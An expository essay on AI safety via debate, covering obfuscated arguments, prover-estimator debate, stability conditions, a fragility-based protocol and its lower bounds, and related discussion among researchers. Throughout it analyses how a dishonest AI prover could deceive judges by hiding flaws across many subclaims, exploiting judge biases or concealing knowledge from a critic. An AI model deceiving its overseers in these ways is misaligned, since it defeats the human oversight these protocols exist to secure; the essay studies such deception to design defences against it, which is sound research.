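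The critic could also choose an answer first and fit the question to it. For example, it could draw a map, pick a route between two towns, and measure it. If the route is at most 10 km long, the critic asks whether there is a route of at most 10 km. If not, it asks whether there is a route longer than 10 km that never passes through the same place twice. The critic knows the answer is yes in both cases. But finding short routes is easy and finding long ones is hard in general, so an honest prover whose argument is only about short routes could fail this test.

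A reader objected that a dishonest prover's copy could always answer "I don't know". That answer would count against the prover only if the planted question were no harder than the questions in its argument. One of the researchers replied that they didn't know how to state this assumption usefully, and that a better protocol was coming. In that protocol, prover-estimator debate, the critic only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

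### How often would this happen?

The evidence from human debates is suggestive but weak. Barnes told Filan that the team had written several of these arguments and judged informally that someone with practice could produce them reliably. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But AI systems may be better than people at building such arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the problem more seriously because it came up without anyone looking for it, and they think training will probably lead to obfuscation in some settings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, treats obfuscation as the main reason a debate could reach a different verdict from an examination of the whole argument. If obfuscation wins debates, training will reward it even if people rarely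 think of it.

The problem may also be rare, because the prover has to spread a small chance of error over a great many claims without the claims contradicting each other. This is easy with factors, since "no factor here" is consistent with every other answer. In a reply to the 2024 post, a reader suggested that it may often be much harder elsewhere, and that it might be possible to recognise the cases where the prover can do it.

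Milder cases are probably common. If someone asks for the best bridge design, the prover may offer the best one it has found, knowing that more work would probably produce a better one. A critic with more time can then win by finding it. The judge could hold the debate twice, giving each side the extra time in turn, and see whether the verdict changes. This test doesn't work for factoring, because a critic who has searched for twice as long usually still hasn't found a factor.

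## What changes when the critic gives probabilities and the prover picks where to look?

In the factoring debate, the critic loses because it has to point to the interval that contains a factor. In prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025, revised July 2026), the critic, called the "estimator", only has to give probabilities for the prover's subclaims, and the prover chooses which subclaim to debate next. The prover earns points by showing that the critic's probabilities are wrong, so it no longer benefits from a mistake that neither player can find.

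### How a debate runs

The players agree in advance how the answers to the subclaims determine the answer to a claim. For example, the claim might hold only if all its subclaims do, or it might hold if most of them do. The debate then goes like this:

1. The prover answers the question, for example by claiming that a certain number is prime.
2. The critic states a probability that the claim is true. The prover receives up to one point, in proportion to the probability that the critic gave to the prover's answer.
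3. The prover bets that the critic's probability is too low or too high, or declines to bet.
4. The prover breaks the claim down into subclaims.
5. The critic gives a joint distribution over the answers, meaning a probability for every pattern of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 such patterns.
6. The joint distribution implies a probability for the claim itself, which may differ from the one the critic gave earlier. If it differs in the direction the prover bet on, the prover gains the difference times the stake. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
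7. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the next claim to debate. The critic's probability for it carries over, the stake goes up, and the players return to step 3.
8. When the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, the prover bets one last time, and the person's answer settles the bet.

The critic loses whatever the prover gains. For example, if the critic first gives a claim a probability of 30% and then a joint distribution that implies 50%, a prover who bet that 30% was too low gains 0.2 times the stake.

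The judge answers a question only at the end. Sometimes that question is about one piece of a longer proof that the prover says it has. Cross-examination now happens only here, where a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the piece, so the prover can't invent a new proof to suit its bets.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Take the factoring debate again, with ten intervals. The prover falsely claims that the number is prime. Both players know that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, but neither knows which.

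The critic first gives the claim a probability of 0, so the prover gets nothing in step 2. The critic then gives a joint distribution in which exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a probability of 0.9 of being true. But the probability that all ten are true is 0, which matches the critic's first estimate, so the prover can't gain from the first bet.

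Now the prover has to pick an interval. Suppose the judge could check it immediately. If the prover bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 times the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake once in ten, so it breaks even on average. Betting that 0.9 is too high does no better.

If the interval is still too large to check, the prover divides it into ten smaller ones. The critic now says that with probability 0.9 none of them contains a factor, and that otherwise exactly one does. This raises the probability of each new subclaim to 0.99, and after six rounds it is 0.999999. The stakes are also higher by then, but the prover's average gain is still zero unless it can locate the factor more reliably than by guessing.

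Under the earlier rules, a critic who knew just as little caught this prover only once in a million debates. Under the new rules, the critic can defend itself every time by giving probabilities that honestly reflect what it doesn't know.

The critic has to give a joint distribution because ten separate probabilities don't determine how likely the claim is. If the ten subclaims were independent and each had a probability of 0.9, they would all be true with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. This would contradict the critic's first estimate of 0, and the prover could gain 0.35 times the stake by betting that the estimate was too low.

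### When a true argument loses

A dishonest critic can use the same distribution against a true claim. Suppose the number is prime. The critic again gives the claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. These statements are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the first bet. All ten subclaims are true, but the critic's probability of 0.9 for each is off by only 0.1.

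The prover is now certain to win its next bet, but it won't win much. If the stake doubles from 1 to 2 and the judge checks the chosen interval, the prover gains 0.2 points. If the players divide the interval once more before the judge looks, the stake is 4 but the critic's error is only 0.01, so the prover gains 0.04. An honest critic would have given the prover a full point in step 2. The dishonest critic has completely rejected a true claim with almost no penalty.

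To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover's argument to be stable. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall probability of being true, without assuming anything about the other subclaims. In the example, each marginal probability is 0.9. An argument is ρ-stable if the error in the conclusion is never more than ρ times the largest error in a marginal probability:

|probability of the conclusion − correct answer| ≤ ρ × largest |marginal probability − correct answer|

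The correct answer is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The inequality must hold for every joint distribution the critic could give.

If a claim needs all ten subclaims and all ten are true, ρ is 10, because errors of 0.1 in the subclaims can lead to an error of 1 in the conclusion. If the claim needs only six of the ten, the critic has to say that at least five subclaims are false to reject it. When each is false with probability 0.1, one is false on average, so the probability that five or more are false is at most 0.2. The largest possible error in the conclusion is then 0.2, and ρ is 2.

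### What an honest prover can expect

If the argument is ρ-stable and the stake grows by a factor of ρ each round, an honest prover can make up for whatever a dishonest critic takes away in step 2. The prover always bets toward the truth and picks the subclaim on which the critic's marginal probability is furthest off.

For example, let ρ be 2, and suppose the critic gives a true claim a probability of only 0.2. The prover gets 0.2 points in step 2. The players break down the claim and then one of its subclaims, and the prover picks true subclaims to which the critic gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9:

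| The prover bets on | Stake | Critic's probability | What settles the bet | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original claim | 1 | 0.2 | Its subclaims imply at least 0.4 | At least 0.2 |
| The first subclaim picked | 2 | 0.7 | Its own subclaims imply at least 0.8 | At least 0.2 |
| The second subclaim picked | 4 | 0.9 | The judge says it is true | 0.4 |

The first subclaim has the largest error, so no other is off by more than 0.3. With ρ = 2, the probability that the subclaims imply for the claim is therefore off by at most 0.6, so it is at least 0.4. The three bets bring in at least 0.8 points, so the prover ends with at least one point in total.

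This works whatever probabilities the critic gives. Let e₀ be the critic's error on the original claim, e₁ its error on the first subclaim the prover picks, and so on up to e_d. The first bet yields at least e₀ − ρe₁, the second at least ρ(e₁ − ρe₂), and the last yields ρ^d·e_d. These amounts form a telescoping sum: the −ρe₁ in the first bet cancels the ρe₁ in the second, and each later pair of terms cancels the same way. The total is therefore at least e₀, which is exactly what the prover missed out on in step 2.

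Some of the early bets may lose. A critic who keeps its probabilities consistent for several rounds can delay its losses, but its probability is eventually checked against the judge's answer, when the stake is highest.

This is the completeness theorem, apart from some small tolerances. It holds against critics of any size because the prover never has to work out how the critic chose its probabilities. But it requires the prover to know the correct answer to every subclaim in its argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. The theorem gives no guarantee on questions where the prover doesn't know these answers or has no stable argument.

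We could accept less stable arguments by letting the stake grow faster. If it grew tenfold each round, the prover who needed all ten subclaims would get its full point. But the largest payoff is fixed, so one point would be worth very little. After six rounds, the first stake would be a millionth of the last, compared with 1/64 when ρ = 2, and the reward for honesty would be too small to distinguish from the noise from the later bets.

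In their theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose the number of rounds so that a point is worth about 1/n of the largest payoff, where n is the length of the question. If the critic had to pick subclaims at random from an argument with n^c steps, as in the obfuscated debates, the difference between honesty and dishonesty would be only about 1/n^c, and learning from it would take far more debates.

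A prover with a true but unstable argument therefore loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the players' moves look the same whether an unstable argument is true or false. The prover needs only one stable argument for each claim, and training should teach it to use that one, since the others lose. If no stable argument exists, a loss for the prover doesn't show that the claim is false.

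### A critic that exists but that nobody can build

The soundness theorem covers provers who sometimes lie, whether or not their arguments are stable. For any fixed prover, there is a critic of limited size who keeps the prover's average payoff down to roughly the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover who is right 70% of the time gets at most about 0.7 points on average, compared with at least about 1 for an honest prover with stable arguments.

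The critic doesn't have to know the answers. Suppose the prover always says yes, half the claims are true, and neither player can tell which. The critic can give every claim a probability of 0.5. The prover then gets half a point for each claim, which matches how often it is right.

In general, the critic's probabilities only have to be good enough that this prover can't distinguish them from the truth. Suppose we replace the true answers to the subclaims with random answers drawn from the critic's distribution. The distribution is indistinguishable from the truth if this changes every test's average result over all questions by less than δ. A test here is any short calculation that may consult the prover a few times.

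If the critic's distributions pass all these tests, the prover gains little from its bets. Each bet compares the critic's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by its new distribution. The prover can't distinguish either the earlier probability or the new distribution from the truth, so it can gain at most 2δ on average from any difference between them. After d rounds, and allowing for another δ in step 2, the prover has gained at most (2d + 1)δ more than it deserves.

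To show that such a critic exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues improve a very bad one step by step:

1. Start with a critic who gives every pattern of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that distinguishes the critic's answers from the true ones by at least δ on average.
3. Adjust the critic's probabilities in the direction the test indicates, and correct them so that they still add up to 1.
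4. Repeat until there is no such test.

For example, suppose the critic gives every subclaim a probability of 0.5, and the prover bets "too low" on some of them. If 80% of the subclaims it bets on are true, the prover gains 0.3 times the stake on average. But the critic can run the prover to find out which subclaims it would bet on, then raise the probabilities of those. The prover may then start betting on others, and the critic has to adjust again.

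This method is called online gradient descent. Each adjustment brings the critic's probabilities closer to the truth by at least a certain amount, on average over the questions. The critic starts at a limited distance from the truth, so with q subclaims there are at most about 2^q/δ² adjustments. The finished critic repeats all the adjustments for each new question, without needing the true answers.

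But nobody can carry out the construction, because step 2 compares the critic's answers with the true ones, which may take exponential time to find. The proof shows only that a short list of adjustments exists. The critic is similar to the efficient one in the factoring debate, which has the factor written into its program, but that critic can refute only one false claim. The critic in the soundness theorem has to do well on average over a huge range of questions, and it is far too small to contain a table of their answers.

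Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the critic's effort as comparable to the prover's. With an allowance of η on the prover's payoff, the critic is a circuit of size O(q·4^q·n·d²/η²), and any of its gates may run the prover. They treat the factor 4^q as a constant because q, the number of subclaims, doesn't depend on the length of the question, but the factor is about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for twenty.

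The constant is very large, though. Telling an honest prover from a dishonest one requires η to be much smaller than 1/n, which makes the critic's size grow slightly faster than n³. Writing out the whole argument takes about n^c steps, so the theorem guarantees a saving only if c is greater than 3. If c = 4 and ρ = 2, each claim needs 16 subclaims, and 4^16 is more than 4 billion. The bound would then guarantee a saving only for questions at least tens of billions of bits long. The bound may be much too pessimistic, since a trained critic could find shortcuts, but the theorem doesn't show that the critic will find them.

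### Why the prover has to commit first

An honest prover loses nothing by committing to its strategy first, but the critic in the soundness theorem has to be tailored to one prover. If the critic's strategy were fixed first, a different prover could use a test that the construction didn't cover, find probabilities that were too high or too low, and bet on them.

The theorems therefore describe a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. If, on nearly all questions, the prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, then in every approximate equilibrium of this kind the prover's answer is correct on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions. The designers choose the tolerance ε. With ε = 0.01, the prover is correct on more than 95% of the questions.

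An honest prover can expect about one point whatever the critic does. A prover who is wrong on a share γ of the questions can expect only about 1 − γ points against the best critic. If γ were larger than the tolerances allow, the prover would gain by switching to honesty, so its strategy couldn't be part of an equilibrium.

We can also use the payoffs to check whether training has worked. If the prover's average payoff stays close to one point against a well-trained critic, the prover must be answering most questions correctly. If the payoff is much lower, the prover may be dishonest, or it may lack stable arguments or the knowledge to defend them. A high payoff against a poorly trained critic shows little, because it may result from the critic's mistakes.

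The result holds on average over questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict in any particular debate. The later protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has a guarantee for each question and doesn't need a leader, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed that some averaging was necessary.

### The mistake in the first preprint

The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the paper as authors, found the mistake and corrected it by using marginal probabilities.

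The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and each subclaim is supported by five pieces of evidence, at least three of which must hold up. Suppose also that all 50 pieces are in fact sound.

Under the original definition, a small error meant that each piece of evidence had a probability close to 1 whatever the earlier answers were. If each piece fails with probability at most 10% in this sense, three or more of the five fail less than 1% of the time. The whole claim then fails at most about 8% of the time, which is below the 10% limit for each piece of evidence, so the argument looks very stable.

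But the critic may say that the failures are correlated: three of the five pieces of evidence for one of the ten subclaims are false, with the subclaim and the pieces chosen at random. Each piece then has a marginal probability of 0.94 of being true, yet the claim is certainly false under the critic's probabilities. The original definition doesn't count this as a small error, because once two of the pieces have failed, the critic is sure that a third will. Under the corrected definition, the error on each piece is 0.06 and the error in the conclusion is 1, so ρ is about 17.

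In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that accompanied the first preprint, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) suggested building stable arguments from independent pieces of evidence. They took the idea from John von Neumann, who had shown how to make reliable circuits from unreliable parts by letting several copies vote. They reported a proof that any argument has a stable version if there is enough independent evidence for each thing the judge has to assess.

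That proof used the original definition. As the example shows, under the corrected definition voting doesn't make an argument stable, even if the evidence really is independent, because a dishonest critic can say that it isn't. In the example, voting makes things slightly worse, since ρ was only 10 when the claim depended directly on its ten subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also gave the example of an argument in which believing each subclaim with 90% probability leads to believing the conclusion with 95% probability. No argument can guarantee this under the corrected definition. If the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, the critic can assign a 10% probability to the case where exactly the subclaims that would overturn it are false, which leaves the conclusion with a probability of only 90%. So ρ is never less than 1, and errors may stay the same size from one round to the next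 but aren't guaranteed to shrink.

Even with a better construction, someone would have to decide whether the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could tell.

### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The July 2026 version still has that title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the obfuscated arguments problem.

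Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said that most experiments since the original human debates had been too small or too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped to run more debates with people and to build question sets designed to provoke such arguments. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who study each debate closely. These experiments should test whether the judges get the right answer very reliably, not just whether they do significantly better than without a debate.

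Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds. The paper shows that obfuscated arguments threaten only the completeness of debate, whereas many people had thought they made it unsound. Pfau wondered whether Barnes had already known the result, or doubted that the small critics in the theorem would matter in practice.

Barnes replied that the problem had always been completeness, since anyone can make a debate sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to distinguish long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in their original report.

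I think Barnes is right about this. In the prime-number example, the critic's best reply to a false claim is also a very good reply to a true one, so the prover loses either way. The new rules are still progress, because they give the prover a reason to avoid suspicious arguments, whereas ignoring all such arguments would require the judge to recognise them. If the theorem's assumptions hold in training, a dishonest prover can no longer win with an obfuscated argument.

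How much this helps depends on how often honest players have a stable argument. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But an AI model might learn to translate a language without seeing translated examples, and then have no short and stable argument that a translation is correct. Barnes thought such cases might be fairly rare.

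Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step has to be right. Barnes was describing the original definition, under which errors had to shrink in every round. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, but in such a proof ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the advantage over searching the whole argument disappears.

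Barnes also pointed out that an argument has to be compact as well as stable, and that improving one often worsens the other. The key is how quickly the players get evidence about who is dishonest as they work down the argument. Irving added that the prover must be able to answer its own subclaims. Without this condition, one could use algebra to encode almost any problem so that its answer is spread over many related questions. This would provide plenty of evidence, but neither player could evaluate it.

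Pfau proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by having players debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The players can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest player can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the proof doesn't settle the question. The honest player then has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

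### What the critic has to know

In the soundness theorem, the critic can run the prover's strategy, so it can find out anything useful the prover knows. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. In the prime-number example, a prover who secretly knew the factor could pick the interval that contains it and bet that the critic's probability of 0.9 was too high. The prover would gain 0.9 times the stake by exposing the false subclaim in its own argument.

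Irving answered that the players should be the same or very similar models, and that the critic should be able to see the prover's context or its reasoning. He didn't expect that the prover could hide anything from such a critic. He would expect a prover that was stronger than the critic, or very different from it, to find arguments that the critic couldn't defend against.

The judge can also make errors. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined human judges who always find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit this bias. The critic could try to predict the judges' answers instead of the truth, but those answers might contradict each other. The prover could then win its bets either because the critic disagreed with the judges or because the critic contradicted itself.

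Irving replied that debate is a faster way to do a much larger evaluation, in which people would examine every branch of the argument. So we have to ask whether that larger evaluation would be safe even with some errors, and separately whether training on debates gives the same results. If people are systematically biased, the larger evaluation may already be unsafe. Irving thought better rules might protect against some of these biases. He was especially worried about using debate to assess AI safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety method will work.

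## What if the critic may object that an argument is too fragile?

In prover-estimator debate, the critic's strategy has to fit one particular prover, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a protocol without these two limits in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, the critic gives no probabilities but may object that the prover's argument is too fragile, meaning that a small number of errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If the objection is correct, the prover loses, even if the claim is true.

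### How a round works

The players agree in advance on the number of rounds and on a limit ρ for how fragile an argument may be. The prover answers the question, and each round then goes like this:

1. The prover breaks the claim down into subclaims and says which of them are true. It loses if these answers don't lead to its answer about the claim.
2. The critic calculates how fragile the conclusion is, given these answers. If the result is above ρ, the prover loses.
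3. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation.
4. This subclaim becomes the next claim, and the prover has to stand by the answer it gave.

After the last round, the judge checks the remaining subclaim, and the prover wins if its answer was right.

Suppose the prover claims that most of 99 studies support a treatment, when only 49 do. It could say that 50 do, which takes only one lie, but the critic would object that a single error could overturn the conclusion. To avoid the objection, the prover has to claim a comfortable majority, such as 66. That takes 17 lies, and a critic who picks one of the 66 studies at random finds a lie about a quarter of the time.

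If exactly 50 studies support the treatment, the claim is true, but an honest prover loses to the same objection. So a critic's win on this objection shows that the argument is fragile but doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure of fragility comes from query complexity, the study of how few bits of an input one must read to answer a question about it. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces the measure to work by Avishay Tal in 2013 and by Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan in 2016.

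A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing the prover's answers to exactly those subclaims would change the conclusion. We give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, in such a way that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 together. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight we can reach:

maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain subclaim i, for every i

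This is a linear program, and every linear program has a partner called its dual. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least 0, so that every sensitive block contains a weight of at least 1, and looks for the smallest total:

minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i, where Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B, for every sensitive block B

The maximum and minimum totals are always equal. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the maximum as packing in as many blocks as possible and the minimum as hitting every block with as little weight as possible.

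For example, suppose a claim holds if A is true and at least two of B, C and D are true. A might be the statement that a trial's data are genuine, and B, C and D the statements that three separate analyses are correct. The prover says that all four are true. The claim fails if A is false or if two of the analyses are wrong. We can give weight 1 to the block {A} and 1/2 to each pair of analyses, for a total of 2.5. In the dual, A gets weight 1 and each analysis gets 1/2, which also adds up to 2.5. Since the totals match, neither total can be improved.

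The critic divides the dual weights by 2.5 to get probabilities, so it picks A 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. It has a 40% chance of finding the lie if A is false, and the same chance of finding a wrong analysis if two are wrong. If it picked all four equally often, it would find a lie about A only 25% of the time.

The block weights give a dishonest prover's best strategy for hiding a lie, which is to lie about A alone 40% of the time and about each pair of analyses 20% of the time. Each subclaim is then false with probability 40%, so a critic who looks at only one subclaim can't catch the lie more than 40% of the time. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimator protocol, by contrast, a dishonest critic spread small doubts over many true subclaims. They show that the stability bound ρ measures the same thing, so both protocols can handle the same arguments.

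The value depends on the prover's answers as well as on the rule for combining them:

| Claim | Prover's answers | Critic picks | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support the treatment | 66 do | One of the 66 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| Most of 99 studies support the treatment | 50 do | One of the 50 | 50 |
| All q subclaims hold | All hold | Any subclaim | q |
| At least one of q subclaims holds | One or more hold | One that supposedly holds | 1 |

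With 66 supporting studies, at least 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough. If two thirds of a very large number of studies support the treatment, the value approaches 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1. In the last row, every sensitive block contains all the subclaims that supposedly hold, so the critic can put all the weight on one of them.

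A prover's argument that all q subclaims are false has a value of q instead of 1, because a single error would overturn it. In the factoring debate with ten intervals, "this number is prime" has a value of 10, and "this number is not prime" has a value of 1. But the prover can argue that the number is not prime only if it can identify which interval contains a factor.

The critic can prove that an objection is justified by listing blocks whose weights add up to more than ρ. With 50 of 99 studies, it lists those 50, each with weight 1.

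### Three levels of evidence

Now suppose each study rests on a majority of 99 pieces of evidence, and each piece of evidence on a majority of 99 facts that the judge can check. There are 99³ = 970,299 facts in total. If the main claim is false and the prover says about two thirds of the items hold at every level, the critic reaches a false answer at the bottom level with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64.

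If a round starts with a false answer and passes the fragility check, some of the prover's answers about the subclaims must be wrong. Reversing exactly those answers would give the right conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. The block has a dual weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so the critic picks one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ, without having to know which ones are wrong. The same holds in every round, so the critic picks a wrong answer in all d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

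An honest prover with a robust argument never loses, so the players can repeat the debate and the judge can reject the claim after a single loss. With 300 repetitions, a prover with a false claim escapes rejection less than 1% of the time, and the judge checks 300 facts instead of 970,299. If the agreed limit allowed majorities of 50 out of 99, the guaranteed chance of catching a false claim in one debate would fall to 1 in 50³, or 1 in 125,000. The judge would then need about 576,000 repetitions to be equally sure, which saves little over checking every fact.

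This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike in the estimator protocol, because only the critic's picks are random. Neither player has to commit to a strategy first, because the same sampling rule works against every prover. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both players. For the critic, this is true only in the repeated debate, and only up to a small probability of failure. In a single debate, a critic who knows which study is fraudulent does better by picking it than by following the rule.

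As in the estimator protocol, the honest prover has to know the answers to its own subclaims. A prover who is right about the majority but wrong about one of the 66 studies can still lose. With only one level, 16 repetitions are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time, but they also give this prover about a one in five chance of losing.

### Why a cleverer protocol wouldn't help much

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, so players can ask for people's answers but can't inspect how people reach them. In general, checking an argument takes on the order of ρ^d questions, and their bound of m/q^d for arguments in which every subclaim must hold is a special case.

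The proof combines the judge and an honest critic into one checker, who can see the whole tree of subclaims and talk to the prover. Suppose the claim is true and the checker asks at most m questions about the facts at the bottom of the tree.

1. For each fact, write down the probability that the checker asks about it. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Let R be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree. Pick a sensitive block of facts at random, in proportion to the best block weights. Each fact is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/R, so the checker's probabilities for the facts in the block add up to at most m/R on average. At least one block is no worse than this average.
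3. Reverse the answers to the facts in that block. The claim is now false, but the checker can notice only by asking about one of these facts, which happens with probability at most m/R.

We still have to show that R is at least ρ^d if every step in the tree has a value of at least ρ. We can build a block that the checker rarely looks at from the top down. We choose a set of subclaims that the checker visits at most 1/ρ of the time, then do the same below each of them, and so on. Each level divides the checker's chance of reaching the block by at least ρ.

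A checker who is right at least 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions. For three levels with ρ = 4, this is 52 questions. The protocol needs 147 repetitions to catch a false claim 90% of the time, which is within a factor of three of this minimum.

The bound applies to one particular tree and assumes that the facts at the bottom of it are all different. Another argument for the same claim might be less fragile. The bound also counts the critic's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result that a judge can decide some debates by reading about log n bits. Their critic already knows the correct value of every gate and can simply name the faulty one.

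In the fragility protocol, an honest critic only solves a linear program and picks at random, which the judge could do with a computer. A second player is useful only if it knows something about where the errors are. Li and colleagues leave open whether a critic who can solve the same problems as the prover could beat the limit, perhaps by exploiting what the prover can't compute.

### Why a proof is expensive to defend

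Every step of a formal proof has to be correct, so the proof's fractional block sensitivity is its number of steps, and recursion doesn't reduce it. If the prover splits a proof of 1,048,576 steps in half 20 times, each split has a value of 2, but those values multiply to 2^20, which is 1,048,576. Splitting the proof into 1,024 parts of 1,024 steps gives the same product.

Small splits also let a fragile argument pass the critic's check. With a limit of 4, the critic can't object to any of the 20 halvings. The fragility shows up only in the number of rounds, so designers have to limit both ρ and the depth of the debate.

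A claim can therefore have a flawless proof and still take too much work to defend in this game. A claim about 99 studies can't be proved mathematically, but defending it takes only a few checks. If the prover keeps winning, the claim is very likely true, though it may not be provable.

A computer program can check the steps of a formal proof without relying on anyone's judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs of their mathematical subclaims in the proof assistant Lean and debate only the rest. Suppose a conclusion needs all of its 100 lemmas and 66 of 99 studies. Each lemma is a sensitive block by itself, so the argument has a value of about 104. Once Lean has checked the lemmas, the prover can't lie about them, and the value falls to 3.9.

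People still have to check that each formal statement means what the debaters think it means. If the conclusion needs all 100 lemmas, one bad translation can invalidate the argument, but checking 100 translations is much less work than checking a million steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it an optimistic hope that the important problems divide into precise ones for a proof checker and fuzzy ones for debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a legal contract in which a human expert must judge every passage correct. Such a contract doesn't fit neatly into either group, because every passage matters, as in a proof, but no program can check them.

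### Assuming more about the oracle

The lower bound allows for oracles whose answers follow no pattern. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove a related limit for oracles that answer at random. No short proof can establish what a computation does with such answers in general, even if the judge may question the prover and the prover has limited computing power. Some protocols published in 2026 avoid these limits by assuming that the oracle has more structure.

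Chen and colleagues show that one query is enough if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. In a small example, the oracle squares its input, and the computation queries it at 2 and 5. The prover commits to a polynomial G(i) = 3i − 1, which lists the queries (G(1) = 2 and G(2) = 5), and a polynomial F, which lists the answers. If the prover is honest, F(i) = (3i − 1)².

Suppose the prover wants the second answer to be 24 instead of 25. It could commit to F(i) = (3i − 1)² − (i − 1), which gives 4 and 24 as the first two answers. The judge picks a random i from 1 to 1,000, say 7, and asks the oracle about G(7) = 20. The oracle answers 400, but the prover's polynomial gives 394. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree in at most two places, so the judge misses such a lie at most 2 times in 1,000. A separate cryptographic proof shows that the rest of the computation follows from the listed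 answers.

With larger numbers, this works for a million questions even if a single wrong answer would change the result. But the judge asks about a random point on the polynomial, which usually isn't one of the computation's questions. We can extend a database to such points by calculation, but a person can't answer a numerical blend of questions. Chen and colleagues see their result as a step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

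Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, assume instead that the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature lets anyone confirm who issued an answer, and the prover can't feasibly forge the signature. The prover gives the judge a short proof that its computation used only signed answers, so the judge doesn't have to ask the oracle anything, no matter how fragile the argument is.

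However, the oracle has to answer and sign every query the computation makes. This is easy for a database, but human experts would have to make 1,000 judgments for a contract with 1,000 passages, so signatures save the judge's time without saving theirs.

Both protocols assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the prover to solve. Guan and colleagues prefer to avoid such assumptions, because AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny and some may turn out to be false.

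Goldwasser and Kalai also show that robustness isn't enough if the prover can predict what the judge will check. They consider a written proof about a majority of the oracle's answers. Anyone should be able to check the proof by a fixed public procedure with a short setup and few questions to the oracle. A dishonest prover can work out which answers the procedure will check, give those truthfully and lie about others. In the fragility protocol, the critic picks at random only after the prover has committed to its answers.

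### Should an argument have to be robust?

The best reason to demand robust arguments is that people make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them. If a conclusion depends on 100 human judgments all being right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%, so checking the whole argument would give little confidence in the result. By contrast, if a conclusion depends on a majority of 99 judgments and 66 support it, any 16 can be wrong without changing the result. Chen and colleagues argue that a result isn't very meaningful if changing a few human answers would alter it.

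They suggest making more tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This works well against random mistakes. With three independent people per question, the majority is right on all 100 questions about 97% of the time. But as in the estimator protocol, voting doesn't help against a dishonest player, because the prover can overturn the conclusion by misreporting just two of the 300 answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a general theory.

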